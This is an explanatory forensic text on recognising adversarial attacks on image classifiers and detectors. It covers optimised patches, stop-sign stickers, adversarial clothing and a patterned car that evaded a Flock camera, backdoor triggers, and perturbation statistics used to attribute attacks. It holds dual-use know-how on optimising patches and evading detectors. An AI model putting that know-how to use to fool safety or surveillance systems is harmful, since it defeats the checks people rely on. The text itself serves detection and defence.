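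$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

where ŷ is the target label and E is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations. In practice, the software pastes the patch into a batch of photographs at random angles, sizes and positions, computes the gradient for the patch's own pixels, takes a step, and repeats with a new batch.

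A patch chosen for its average effect across positions can't be tailored to any one of them. Suppose a one-pixel patch lowers whichever pixel it lands on by 1.5 in the earlier four-pixel classifier, which has weights of 4, −2, 1 and 0. The patch lowers the score by 6 points on the first pixel and 1.5 on the third, raises it by 3 on the second, and has no effect on the fourth. The score falls by only about 1.1 points on average, because each position has its own weight. Convolutional networks are easier to attack this way because they apply the same small filters all over the image, so a pattern that produces a strong response in one corner will usually produce it in the others.

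Brown and colleagues trained patches to make ImageNet classifiers label images as "toaster", and tested each patch size on 400 photographs with the patch in random positions. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective. A patch trained on four models also worked on a fifth. A patch that has to work on an unfamiliar model, in any scene and at any position, must be much larger than one made for a single image.

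In a physical test, the researchers printed a patch as a sticker on an ordinary colour printer. The VGG16 classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker next to the banana, it labelled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They also disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign by penalising its distance from a tie-dye pattern during training. The disguised patch kept much of its effect, so a sticker that looks like decoration may still be an adversarial patch.

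### From the printer to the street

Averaging over transformations comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which introduced it because ordinary adversarial examples tend to fail when the camera's angle or viewpoint changes. Printing adds two more problems. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and a distant camera blurs neighbouring dots together. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues dealt with both in 2016, when they attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames, by adding two penalties to the loss:

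$$\mathrm{NPS}(p)=\sum_i \prod_{c\in C}\lVert p_i-c\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2+(p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The first term, the non-printability score, adds zero for any pixel whose colour is in C, the set of colours the printer can produce. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is lower for smooth areas than for fine speckle. Brown and colleagues left out the printability term. They suggest this may be why their patch fooled Demitasse, a phone app they had not trained on, only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

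The best-known sticker attack targets a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, photographed the sign from many distances and angles and optimised one set of changes over all the photographs. A mask confined the changes to a few rectangles, which the team made from black and white stickers. The classifier classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

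The team tested the altered stop signs on a classifier it had trained itself, using images already cropped to the sign, although The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* describes the target as a self-driving car's image classifier. A real vehicle first has to find the sign in the scene using an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The altered signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in their usual configurations. Later attacks targeted detectors directly.

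Other patches exist only in the image file. LaVAN (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) covers about 2% of an image without touching the main object, and fooled the Inception v3 classifier with very high success rates. On that model's 299-pixel-wide input, the patch would be a square about 42 pixels wide. *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes that both LaVAN and the original patch needed access to the classifier's internals, while a later method, PatchAttack, used reinforcement learning to build patches without it. Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a reward, so using it to attack the deployed model would leave a trail of queries.

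### What a patch leaves in the image

If the attacker pasted the patch into a file, the perturbation is zero outside one region and large inside it. If the values in LaVAN's 42-pixel square change by a root mean square of 100 levels, the perturbation's L2 length is about 28, compared with 16 for an FGSM attack that moves every value in the same image by eight levels. Changes this large survive re-saving much better than the perturbations in earlier sections, especially if the attacker penalised fine detail.

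A printed patch is already in the scene when the camera takes the picture, so there is no clean version of the image to compare against and no perturbation to measure. The closest substitute for a clean image is a frame from the same fixed camera before the patch appeared, or a new photograph of the object with the patch removed.

The region's edges and texture can help distinguish a printed patch from one pasted in digitally. A printed patch shares the lighting, perspective, focus and sensor noise of the objects around it. A digitally pasted patch often has pixel-sharp edges and colours that don't match the shadows in the scene, although a careful attacker can imitate all the features of a printed one.

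The most distinctive trace of a universal patch is the same pattern appearing in every scene, whereas FGSM and Carlini-Wagner compute a new perturbation for each image. Not all patches are universal, however. Sharif and colleagues made each pair of spectacle frames for one wearer, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes PS-GAN, a method that uses a model of visual attention to choose where the patch goes.

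### Testing a suspicious region

Some of the trained attack identifiers discussed later include patches as a class, but an investigator who has the model can learn more from four simple tests.

A saliency map shows how strongly the winning logit responds to each pixel, which helps locate the region that drove the label. If the label is "toaster" and the response is concentrated on a sticker, the sticker is the most likely cause. A real toaster would also produce a strong response, so the map doesn't show whether anyone intended the label.

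A search that needs no model uses local entropy. For a small window in which a share pₖ of the pixels has brightness level k, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

A blank wall scores close to 0 bits, while a window in which all 256 levels are equally common scores 8. Optimised patches tend to score high because their colours vary widely over short distances.

*Jedi*, by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), builds on this. It marks windows with unusually high entropy, uses a neural network to extend the marked area into a plausible patch shape, and paints over that area using the surrounding image. It found 90% of patches on average across several benchmarks and recovered the correct result for up to 94% of successful attacks. Those figures are for busy, optimised textures. The search would probably miss the stop-sign stickers, which were plain black and white, because a window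 that is half black and half white has an entropy of only 1 bit. Foliage and gravel cause false positives because their entropy is high.

To test whether a suspected patch caused the error, the investigator covers the region with matching background and classifies the image again. A black rectangle can change the label by itself, so the investigator also tries several fills and covers areas of the same size elsewhere in the image. If the correct label returns only when this region is covered, the error depends on something in it.

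If no region stands out, the investigator can slide a cover across the whole image and rerun the classifier at each position. On a 224-pixel-wide image, moving a 50-pixel square in steps of 25 pixels takes 64 runs, and at least one of them fully hides any square patch up to 26 pixels wide. *PatchCleanser* uses this idea as a defence. When the classifier's answers under different covers disagree, it adds a second cover to check which answer stays the same. For 62.1% of ImageNet test images, it can prove that no square patch covering 2% of the image would change its correct answer.

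Next, the investigator cuts out the region and pastes it into a hundred or more unrelated clean images, at about the same relative size. If many of them now receive the same wrong label, the region has the effect that Brown and colleagues optimised their patches to have. The count means little without controls. One control is a random patch, which *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark of ready-made patches, also uses for comparison. A second is an ordinary picture of the target class, like the toaster picture Brown and colleagues used. A third is the region itself with its pixels shuffled in small blocks, which keeps the colours but destroys the arrangement.

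A negative result is weaker evidence, because the patch may have been made for one scene or position, or the photograph may have captured it too poorly for the copy to work. If the investigator can get the physical sticker, photographing it in new scenes is a better test.

To compare patches across incidents, the investigator first has to straighten and rescale each photographed patch and even out its brightness, because photographs of the same patch differ in angle, size and lighting. The investigator can then measure how closely the pixels match. A close match between two detailed patterns suggests a common origin, since two separate optimisation runs are unlikely to produce the same pixels. The comparison should include published patches, because the common origin may be public. Brown and colleagues, for example, printed their patch in their paper's appendix and invited readers to try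 it.

### Stickers, words and backdoors

An ordinary sticker can cause an error by hiding something important, such as part of a digit on a speed-limit sign. To check for this, the investigator replaces the suspected patch with a plain sticker of the same size and shape. If the error remains, the covering caused it, not the pattern.

Written words can mislead models that learned from images paired with text. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed this in 2021 with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP recognised an apple, but answered "iPod" with 99.7% confidence after they stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it. The note contained no optimised pattern. An investigator can tell such a note from an optimised patch by rewriting the word in a different hand or typeface, which preserves the effect of the word but should remove that of a pixel pattern.

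A backdoor trigger is harder to distinguish from a patch. The attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain mark appears in the image. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed limits if they carried a small sticker. A trigger can be as simple as a yellow square. As with a patch, covering the trigger restores the correct label, and pasting it elsewhere can reproduce the error. Unlike a patch, a trigger works only on a model that was trained or altered to respond to it.

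The investigator should therefore try the region on an independently trained model. If that model gives the same wrong label, a backdoor in the deployed model is unlikely. If the region has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because a patch optimised on one model may also fail on another. A plain yellow square that works reliably on only one model suggests a backdoor, but a dense, intricate pattern that does the same could be either a backdoor trigger or an optimised patch. The comparison model must have separate training data and must not be built from the same pretrained network, since a backdoor can survive retraining. A version of the deployed model from before the suspected tampering is also useful.

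| Cause | Plain sticker in its place | Pasted into unrelated images | On an independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sticker | Error remains | Little effect | Often a similar error |
| Written word | Error disappears | Labels shift towards the word | Works on many image-text models |
| Adversarial patch | Error disappears | Same label recurs if the patch is universal | Sometimes works |
| Backdoor trigger | Error usually disappears | Same label usually recurs | No effect |

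### Traffic-sign readers in cars on sale

Most results on sign stickers come from tests on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested published attacks on the sign readers in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not transfer well to others, and overall success was much lower than the earlier papers suggested.

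The researchers traced much of the gap to the way many commercial systems store a detected sign until the car has passed its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed during the whole approach. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 85% of frames, the car films it in 30 frames, and one detection is enough to store it. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden on only 0.8% of approaches. Under the same assumptions, a false sign that fools the system in just 5% of frames would register at least once on 79% of approaches. Real frames resemble their neighbours and real systems may wait for several detections, so the true figures would be less extreme, but storing signs would still favour an attacker who fakes a sign over one who hides it.

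In an incident involving a vehicle, the investigator therefore needs the full sequence of frames and the system's final output, not just a single frame with a wrong label.

### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

In the most widely reported street test of 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock Safety surveillance camera, which photographs passing cars and reads their number plates. The test took place in August at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective."

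The pattern came from noRecognition, his project to defeat systems that detect people, faces and vehicles or match faces to identities. Because some of these systems are object detectors, the goal is often different from Brown and colleagues'. A classifier always has to give some label, but a detector reports nothing if its confidence stays below a threshold, so the attacker can try to prevent any detection.

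Accounts differ on how the software makes its patterns. TechSpot describes a reinforcement-learning model that tries a pattern, adjusts it if the detector still finds the object, and tries again. Price's preview, *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, describes a genetic algorithm, which breeds new patterns from the most successful old ones. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog summary of the project's research, may reconcile the two accounts. It describes one group of computers that follows gradients and another that combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, with penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail. The finished print is unlikely to show which method produced it.

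Nearly all the testing took place in software. Swearingen told Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, that he starts with images of people in plain clothes, swaps in a pattern and measures how the detectors respond. By August he had run about 31 million such tests. His patterns reportedly beat all 11 detection and recognition models, but different patterns may have beaten different models. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he says he has beaten every model he tested but is still searching for one pattern that works across many of them at once.

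The simulations did include a good control. According to hamradio.my, the project compares each pattern with a solid black garment covering the same area and counts only the difference as the pattern's effect. Against a person detector taken from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, full-coverage clothing avoided detection in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. That figure doesn't subtract the black garment's rate, and the trials simulated clothing on people, so it is very weak evidence about a car.

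The street test went less smoothly than the first reports suggested. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that the camera recorded the Yaris but its detection software logged nothing, and that the wheels were a challenge. The license plate stayed uncovered. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* cautioned that this was a single test and that no video was available yet.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that in Donut Media's September video, the camera identified an unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photo only when confidence is 75% or higher. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

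Covering the windows changes the car's appearance whatever is printed on the covering. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of the covering, the team would have needed to drive past with a plain wrap over the same panels and windows. None of these accounts describes such a run, although the project uses the same control for clothing. The test shows that a Yaris covered in this way can escape one Flock camera, but not that the pattern was responsible.

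A pattern is likely to do worse on the street than in software. The project worked mainly with openly available detectors, and a commercial camera may use the same architecture with different weights. Distance removes fine detail, and cloth folds as its wearer moves. Two Six Technologies, a technology contractor, describes two attempts at physical attacks, one with duct tape and one with cardboard squares worn on the body. Both failed because the simulation had not captured how the materials bend, wrap and cast shadows. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the project's results promising but points to "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

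Some sellers of adversarial clothing quote success rates. The designer Rachele Didero told The Record that her knitwear works about 60% of the time against YOLO. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argues that such products may be mostly security theatre and that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing.

The Flock case poses two problems for an investigator. If a camera saves a photo only when it detects a vehicle with high confidence, a successful attack leaves no photo, and the evidence has to come from continuous video or a different camera. Comparing patterns across incidents could also miss a common source, because noRecognition plans to generate a separate pattern for each buyer of its clothing. Most of its designs are repeating tiles, though, and the repeat may still be measurable in a clear photograph. That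 would at least distinguish a printed textile pattern from a single patch.

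## Measuring the change when the clean image is available

An investigator who has the clean image can calculate the perturbation, and the attack is much easier to identify from the perturbation than from the adversarial example. Nicholson and Emanuele tested this with 17 classes: FGSM, Square Attack and two versions of PGD, each at four budgets, plus a universal patch. Networks trained on the true perturbations picked the right class 99.4% of the time, while networks trained on the adversarial examples averaged about 55%.

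Those perturbations came straight from the attack software, but an investigator has to work from a saved file and a clean image found elsewhere. A poor match between the two can look like a perturbation even if there was no attack.

### Finding the clean image

The clean image is the exact picture the attacker started from, which may not be the camera's original. If the attacker downloaded a photograph from a website, the website's compressed copy is the clean image, and the photographer's larger file is second best.

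The investigator should first ask whoever uploaded or owns the picture for the clean image. Public datasets are the next place to look, since an attacker who follows published code may also use published images. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) made more than 180,000 adversarial examples from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. A dataset match is especially useful because everyone who downloads the dataset gets the same file.

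Reverse image search tends to find several copies of a picture, at different sizes and compression levels. It's worth testing all of them, because the copy the attacker used should differ much less from the adversarial image than the rest do.

With video, a neighbouring frame can stand in for the clean image if neither the camera nor the scene has moved, but sensor noise changes from frame to frame. If the noise in each frame has a standard deviation of 2 levels, the difference between two frames has a standard deviation of about 2.8. An FGSM perturbation of 8 levels would still show up as two humps in a histogram of the difference, but the noise would hide the exact spacing of the values, as well as any one-level perturbation. Neighbouring frames are most useful for finding patches.

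### Lining up the two images

Both files should go through the same decoder, with the same handling of colour profiles and rotation metadata. The subtraction needs signed numbers, because in the unsigned 8-bit format that image software commonly uses, 92 − 100 gives 248 instead of −8.

If the two images differ in size, the attacker probably resized the picture before attacking it. The investigator then has to repeat the resizing, trying the common crops and interpolation methods until one leaves no outlines of objects in the difference, since outlines are the usual sign of a bad match. If a roof at level 60 meets a sky at level 150, for example, a sideways shift of one pixel produces an apparent change of 90 levels along any vertical edge between them and almost none in the sky. Nicholson and Emanuele point out that such a shift can greatly increase the mean squared error even though no viewer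 would notice it.

A least-squares fit catches smaller mismatches. If d is the difference and x is the clean image, the investigator fits

$$d \approx a + b\,x + s_h\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial h} + s_v\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial v}$$

where the last two terms contain the horizontal and vertical slopes of the clean image. A value of a well away from zero means a brightness offset, b means a change in contrast, and s_h and s_v estimate the shift in pixels. A true perturbation should leave b and both shifts close to zero. Whole-pixel shifts are easy to undo. Correcting a fractional shift requires interpolation, which blurs the clean image and creates a new false perturbation along its edges, so after such a correction only the coarse measurements are worth taking.

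JPEG compression is harder to handle because its rounding can enlarge a perturbation as well as erase it. *Feature Distillation* (2018) traces the enlargement to values that were already near a rounding boundary. For example, with a rounding step of 20, a wave pattern with a strength of 9 in the clean image rounds to 0. If the attack raises the strength to 11, it rounds to 20, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 20. Every JPEG file contains its table of rounding steps, so when the adversarial example is a JPEG, the investigator can compress the clean image with the same table before subtracting. This removes much of the false difference but can't restore what compression erased.

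AI image tools can leave even larger changes. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) passed photographs through the autoencoder, the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Even with no attack, the rebuilt pictures differed from the originals by a typical 13 levels, going by the reported signal-to-noise ratio, which is more than the change from an FGSM attack with a budget of 8. An investigator who finds a difference of this size should ask whether someone used an AI tool to edit or enlarge the picture.

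### What to measure, and in what order

**Changed pixels.** The quickest test is to map every pixel that differs. A pasted patch appears as one solid region, while the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner appears as scattered points. If almost the whole frame has changed, an L-infinity attack is likely. Sparse changes of one intensity level across a large photograph suggest an L2 attack whose smaller changes were lost to rounding.

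The next step is to make a histogram of how many pixel values changed by each amount, excluding values so close to black or white that clipping could have limited their change. The share of values that changed by the largest amount, counting unchanged values in the total, distinguishes several attacks. It should be close to 100% for FGSM and the L-infinity version of Square Attack, lower for PGD, and very low for most L2 attacks.

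The investigator calculates all three norms for each image and compares them across the set. A steady L2 norm doesn't by itself indicate an L2 attack, because a fixed L-infinity budget usually keeps the L2 norm fairly constant too. The histogram shows which of the two norms the attacker limited.

Published perturbation lengths give a rough scale for comparison. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) looked for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded on ImageNet photographs after rounding. The average L2 length was 9.18 for FGSM, 4.90 for the basic iterative method, 1.85 for L2 PGD and 1.70 for a short Carlini-Wagner search. Real attackers may well use more than the minimum, so a long perturbation is weak evidence against any of these attacks.

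PGD's step size can leave some levels of pixel change with few or no pixels. To check for this, the investigator compares the count at each level with the counts on either side, using only pixels with values away from black and white. A few stray values don't matter, but regularly spaced gaps that recur across the set of images are evidence of PGD.

**Blocks.** To look for flat blocks, the investigator counts how often neighbouring pixels changed in the same direction within a colour channel. If the directions were unrelated, they would agree half the time. Within Square Attack's blocks, agreement is close to 100% except at the edges. In the vertical stripes the attack starts with, agreement is that high only between vertical neighbours. JPEG compression also leaves blocks, but they lie on a fixed 8-pixel grid, whereas Square Attack places its squares at random.

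**Spectrum.** The frequency spectrum shows how much of a perturbation is coarse and how much is fine. Shaar and colleagues take a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the perturbation in each colour channel, square the magnitudes, and average them within concentric rings. The innermost ring holds the coarsest patterns.

Some studies instead compare the spectra of the two images. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) expresses the differences as percentages because natural images have far more strength in coarse patterns than in fine ones. In absolute terms, a small percentage change in the coarse patterns could outweigh a large one in the fine patterns.

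If FGSM's directions were unrelated from pixel to pixel, its spectrum would be flat. Square Attack's stripes don't vary vertically, so all their energy should lie along the horizontal frequency axis. Both predictions are derived from the algorithms, and the experimental results are less clear-cut.

In *SpectralDefense* (2021), Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones using only their spectra. The AUC was 99.7% for FGSM and about 98% for the basic iterative method and PGD, but only 61% for DeepFool and 56% for Carlini-Wagner. For the basic iterative method, the middle frequencies carried nearly all the information. The lowest quarter of the frequencies gave 54% and the highest 59%, while either middle quarter gave at least 98%.

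A classifier trained only on FGSM also detected PGD, with an AUC of 97.5%. This means the two attacks disturb the spectrum in much the same way, which helps a detector catch both but makes it harder for an investigator to tell which one was used.

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) tested AutoAttack's component attacks separately. They scored detection by F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. On CIFAR-10, detection using the images' spectra scored 94 and 91 for the two AutoPGD attacks, 64 for Square Attack and 60 for FAB. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, labelling every image as attacked would score 67. On ImageNet, Square Attack was easier to detect, at 78.

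The source model also shapes the spectrum. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that FGSM perturbations were concentrated at the frequencies to which the attacked network was most sensitive, which varied with the dataset and architecture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found the same for PGD. Adversarially trained ImageNet models, for example, are most sensitive to low frequencies, so a perturbation concentrated there could come from an adversarially trained source model just as easily as from an unusual attack.

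It could also mean an attack outside the usual families. Shaar and colleagues' own method changes the autoencoder's compact code instead of the pixels, and its perturbations were more concentrated in coarse patterns than those of the pixel-based attacks they compared. The method also penalises changes above 16 levels without forbidding them. The published signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical change of about 20 levels, so the histogram should have no sharp limit at 16. The investigator should consider this kind of attack when the changes are coarse and large and their histogram has no sharp limit.

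**Correlation between images.** For two perturbations δ and δ′ of the same size, this is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\,\delta'_i}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta'\rVert_2}$$

Attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image should give values near zero. For unrelated noise on a 224-by-224 colour image, r is typically about 0.003. Real perturbations are smoother than noise and can correlate more strongly by chance, so a sensible baseline is the correlation after shifting one of the two perturbations by a random distance.

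A correlation near 1 indicates a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Ambati and colleagues found that universal perturbations formed a clear cluster, while three attacks that look for small changes, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, overlapped. Correlation can also be high if an attacker restarts Square Attack with the same random seed for every image, because each perturbation then begins with the same stripes, some of which may remain when the attack ends.

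Predictions marked "measured" in the table are based on published experiments. The others are derived from the algorithms, and all of them assume a lossless file and an exact clean image.

| Attack | Changed pixels | Histogram and spacing | Share at the largest change | Constant across the set | Blocks and spectrum | Correlation between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nearly all | Two spikes | Nearly 100% | Largest change | No blocks; spectrum follows the source model (measured) | Near 0 |
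| PGD, L-infinity | Nearly all | Two spikes, with a comb between them if steps are large | More than half after a long run (measured) | Largest change | As for FGSM (measured) | Near 0 |
| AutoPGD, L-infinity | Nearly all | Two spikes with an irregular scatter | About 70% (measured for AutoAttack) | Largest change | No blocks | Near 0 |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | Nearly all | Two spikes | Nearly 100% | Largest change | Flat blocks and vertical stripes; coarse spectrum | Near 0 unless the seed repeats |
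| PGD, L2 | Many or few, depending on rounding | One peak at zero | Low | L2 length | No blocks | Near 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), DeepFool | Often few after rounding | One peak at zero | Low | Neither; length varies by image (measured) | No blocks; faint in the image's spectrum (measured) | Near 0 |
| Universal patch, pasted | One region | Wide range | Low | The pattern | Sharp border | High between aligned patches |
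| Universal perturbation | Usually nearly all | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm | The pattern | Same spectrum in every image | Near 1 |

### How saving changes the measurements

After rounding to the nearest level, any budget between 7.5 and 8.5 levels, including the common 0.03, looks the same as 8/255. Even a sharp spike at 8 therefore means only that the budget was about eight levels.

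The uneven pairs that other conversions leave reveal something about the code that saved the file. For a budget of 0.03, or 7.65 levels, and equal numbers of upward and downward changes, the three conversions that *DMS* compares give:

| Conversion | Changes in the file | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest level | +8 and −8 | 0 |
| Drop the fraction | +7 and −8 | −0.5 |
| Round up | +8 and −7 | +0.5 |

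An uneven pair of changes, such as +7 and −8, also narrows the budget, in this case to between 7 and 8 levels. A budget of 0.03 fits that range, but one of exactly 8/255 doesn't, apart from small floating-point errors.

PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, contains both kinds of conversion. Its save_image function adds 0.5 before dropping the fraction, which amounts to rounding to the nearest level. Another function, ToPILImage, multiplied by 255 and dropped the fraction, according to a line of code quoted in the forum post *A small bug for torchvision.transforms*. In another thread, *Difference between two method for save tensor to image*, a user reports getting different results from the two functions. The +7 and −8 pair therefore fits a file saved with ToPILImage, although plenty of other code drops fractions too.

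The first post also describes a more noticeable trace. That line of code could make a value below 0 (black) wrap around to 255, so bright specks in the darkest parts of an image would suggest that the attacker's script didn't clip the values before saving.

Rounding affects L2 attacks more. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, is about a third of a level per value. *Walking on the Edge* models a perturbation as a random direction of fixed length and works out its length after rounding to the nearest level. Applying that model to Nicholson and Emanuele's four L2 budgets gives:

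| L2 budget | Typical change per value, in levels | Values still changed after rounding | L2 length in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 13% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 45% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 70% | 2.05 |

At a budget of 0.5, rounding returns 87% of the values to their clean levels. The length of the change stays about the same because each value that still differs moves a full level. An investigator could measure a plausible length of 0.54 from a file that has lost most of the change's original detail. At a budget of 0.25, the measured length is no longer close to the original either. Real gradients have more extreme values than this model assumes, so a real file would probably keep fewer but larger changes at the higher budgets.

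Nicholson and Emanuele later added L2 budgets of 0.1 to 0.4, and their networks still identified 97% of the true perturbations. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary saved files, because under the same model a budget of 0.2 leaves only about 20 changed values in the whole image.

Dropping the fraction affects small changes very differently. A downward change of a tenth of a level becomes a full level, and an upward change of nine-tenths disappears. About half the changes become −1 and the rest become 0. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation therefore becomes roughly half of a one-level FGSM perturbation, since every value that still changes moves by one level in a direction that helps the attack.

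That probably explains a result in *DMS*. On three ImageNet models, only 25% to 34% of Carlini-Wagner examples still worked after rounding to the nearest level, but 75% to 82% worked after dropping the fraction. More than 95% of PGD examples worked either way. A saved photograph that still fools the model is therefore evidence against an unrepaired Carlini-Wagner attack only if the software rounded to the nearest level. If the changes are almost all −1 and 0, that attack is still a candidate.

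Lorenz and colleagues call L-infinity budgets below half a pixel level unrealistic because saving the image erases such small changes. This is true only if saving rounds pixel values to the nearest level.

### Twenty images: a constructed case

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A content filter passed twenty 224-by-224-pixel PNG images that it should have blocked. All twenty match photographs in a public dataset, so the investigator has the exact clean images.

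In nineteen of them, the least-squares fit finds no shift and no change in brightness or contrast. The changes cover the whole frame, which rules out a patch, and the largest is 8 levels in every image. Upward and downward changes are equally common. Pooled over the nineteen images, the values away from black and white changed by these amounts:

| Size of change in levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
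|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of values | 3% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 3% | 61% |

The attack worked under L-infinity with a budget of about 8 levels. An L2 attack would leave a peak at zero, but 61% of the values are at the limit. The L2 lengths are all close to 10.3, which could suggest an L2 budget if considered alone.

Plain FGSM and Square Attack would both change nearly every value by 8 levels, so neither fits. FGSM with a random start is a closer match, since the version described earlier puts 62.5% of changes at the limit. But that version never produces a change of 0 or 1 level, and 7% of the values here changed by 0 or 1.

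Changes of 2, 4 and 6 levels are each more common than the odd sizes on either side. Steps of 2 levels from a random start produce this comb pattern. The odd sizes add up to 15%, so roughly 30% of the values never reached the limit. AutoPGD would leave a less regular scatter, so it remains a possible but unlikely candidate.

The remaining tests do little to change the conclusion. Neighbouring values moved in the same direction 54% of the time, so there are no blocks. The spectrum is broad, which is consistent with any of several attacks. None of the 171 pairs of perturbations has a correlation above 0.02, so the attacker computed a new perturbation for each image.

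The leading candidate is L-infinity PGD with a budget of about 8 levels, steps of 2 levels and a random start. Variants that use another loss, or that add momentum but still take fixed-size sign steps, could produce the same pattern. The random start also removed the evidence of whether the number of steps was odd or even.

Image 7 is very different from the others. Its histogram has a single peak at zero, with tails reaching 31 levels, and its L2 length is 7.6. An investigator who had only this image might well report an L2 attack. However, the difference from the clean image also has unusually large jumps at every eighth pixel, which suggests JPEG compression more than a switch of attack method, even though the file is a PNG.

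The investigator tests this by saving several of the other images as JPEGs at quality 75 and decoding them again. The spikes at 8 disappear, and the histograms take on the same shape as image 7's. According to the file's history, a colleague had forwarded image 7 through a messaging app, which compressed it, and someone later saved the result as a PNG. In the original upload, which is still on the server, the largest change is 8 levels, 60% of the values are at the limit, and the comb is present again.

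## Identifying the attack when the clean image is missing

The clean image is often unavailable. The investigator can then estimate the perturbation by denoising the adversarial example and subtracting the result from the adversarial example, which leaves a residual. A neural network trained on residuals from known attacks then selects the attack that best matches this residual.

If x is the clean image, δ the perturbation and D the cleaning program, the residual is

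$$r = (x+\delta) - D(x+\delta) = \delta + \big[x - D(x+\delta)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the program's error. It consists of real picture detail that the program removed as noise, which ends up in the residual, and perturbation that the program failed to remove, which is missing from the residual.

In the 17-class test by Nicholson and Emanuele, the subtraction raised accuracy from 54.8% to 85.1%, still well below the 99.4% achieved with true perturbations. It also reduced the standard deviation across four training runs from 15.6 percentage points to 0.8.

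### Ways to estimate the perturbation

The simplest cleaning program is JPEG compression. Nicholson and Emanuele compressed each adversarial example at quality 75, decoded it and subtracted the result.

This works because JPEG rounds the strength of fine wave patterns in larger steps than that of coarse ones. Suppose a fine pattern has a rounding step of 60 and the attack raises its strength from 3 to 5. JPEG rounds the 5 to 0, so the residual contains all 5 units, including the 2 from the attack. Now suppose a coarse pattern has a step of 10. If the attack raises its strength from 101 to 103, JPEG rounds it to 100 and leaves 3 in the residual. If the attack raises it from 104 to 106, JPEG rounds it to 110 and leaves −4, although the attack again added 2. The fine part of the perturbation therefore stays intact in the residual, mixed with fine detail from the picture, but the coarse part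 mostly doesn't.

The quality setting made little difference, since quality 25 gave 84.5%, but the choice of cleaning program mattered much more. Nicholson and Emanuele also tried compressed sensing, which rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels by assuming that a few wave patterns make up most of it. The residuals from this method gave 55.4%, hardly better than the unprocessed images.

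If the file in evidence is already a JPEG, JPEG subtraction with the same rounding table leaves a nearly empty residual, because every frequency's strength is already a multiple of its rounding step. Cropping a few pixels from the top and left before recompressing shifts the 8-pixel grid and avoids this problem, but it can't recover what the first compression destroyed.

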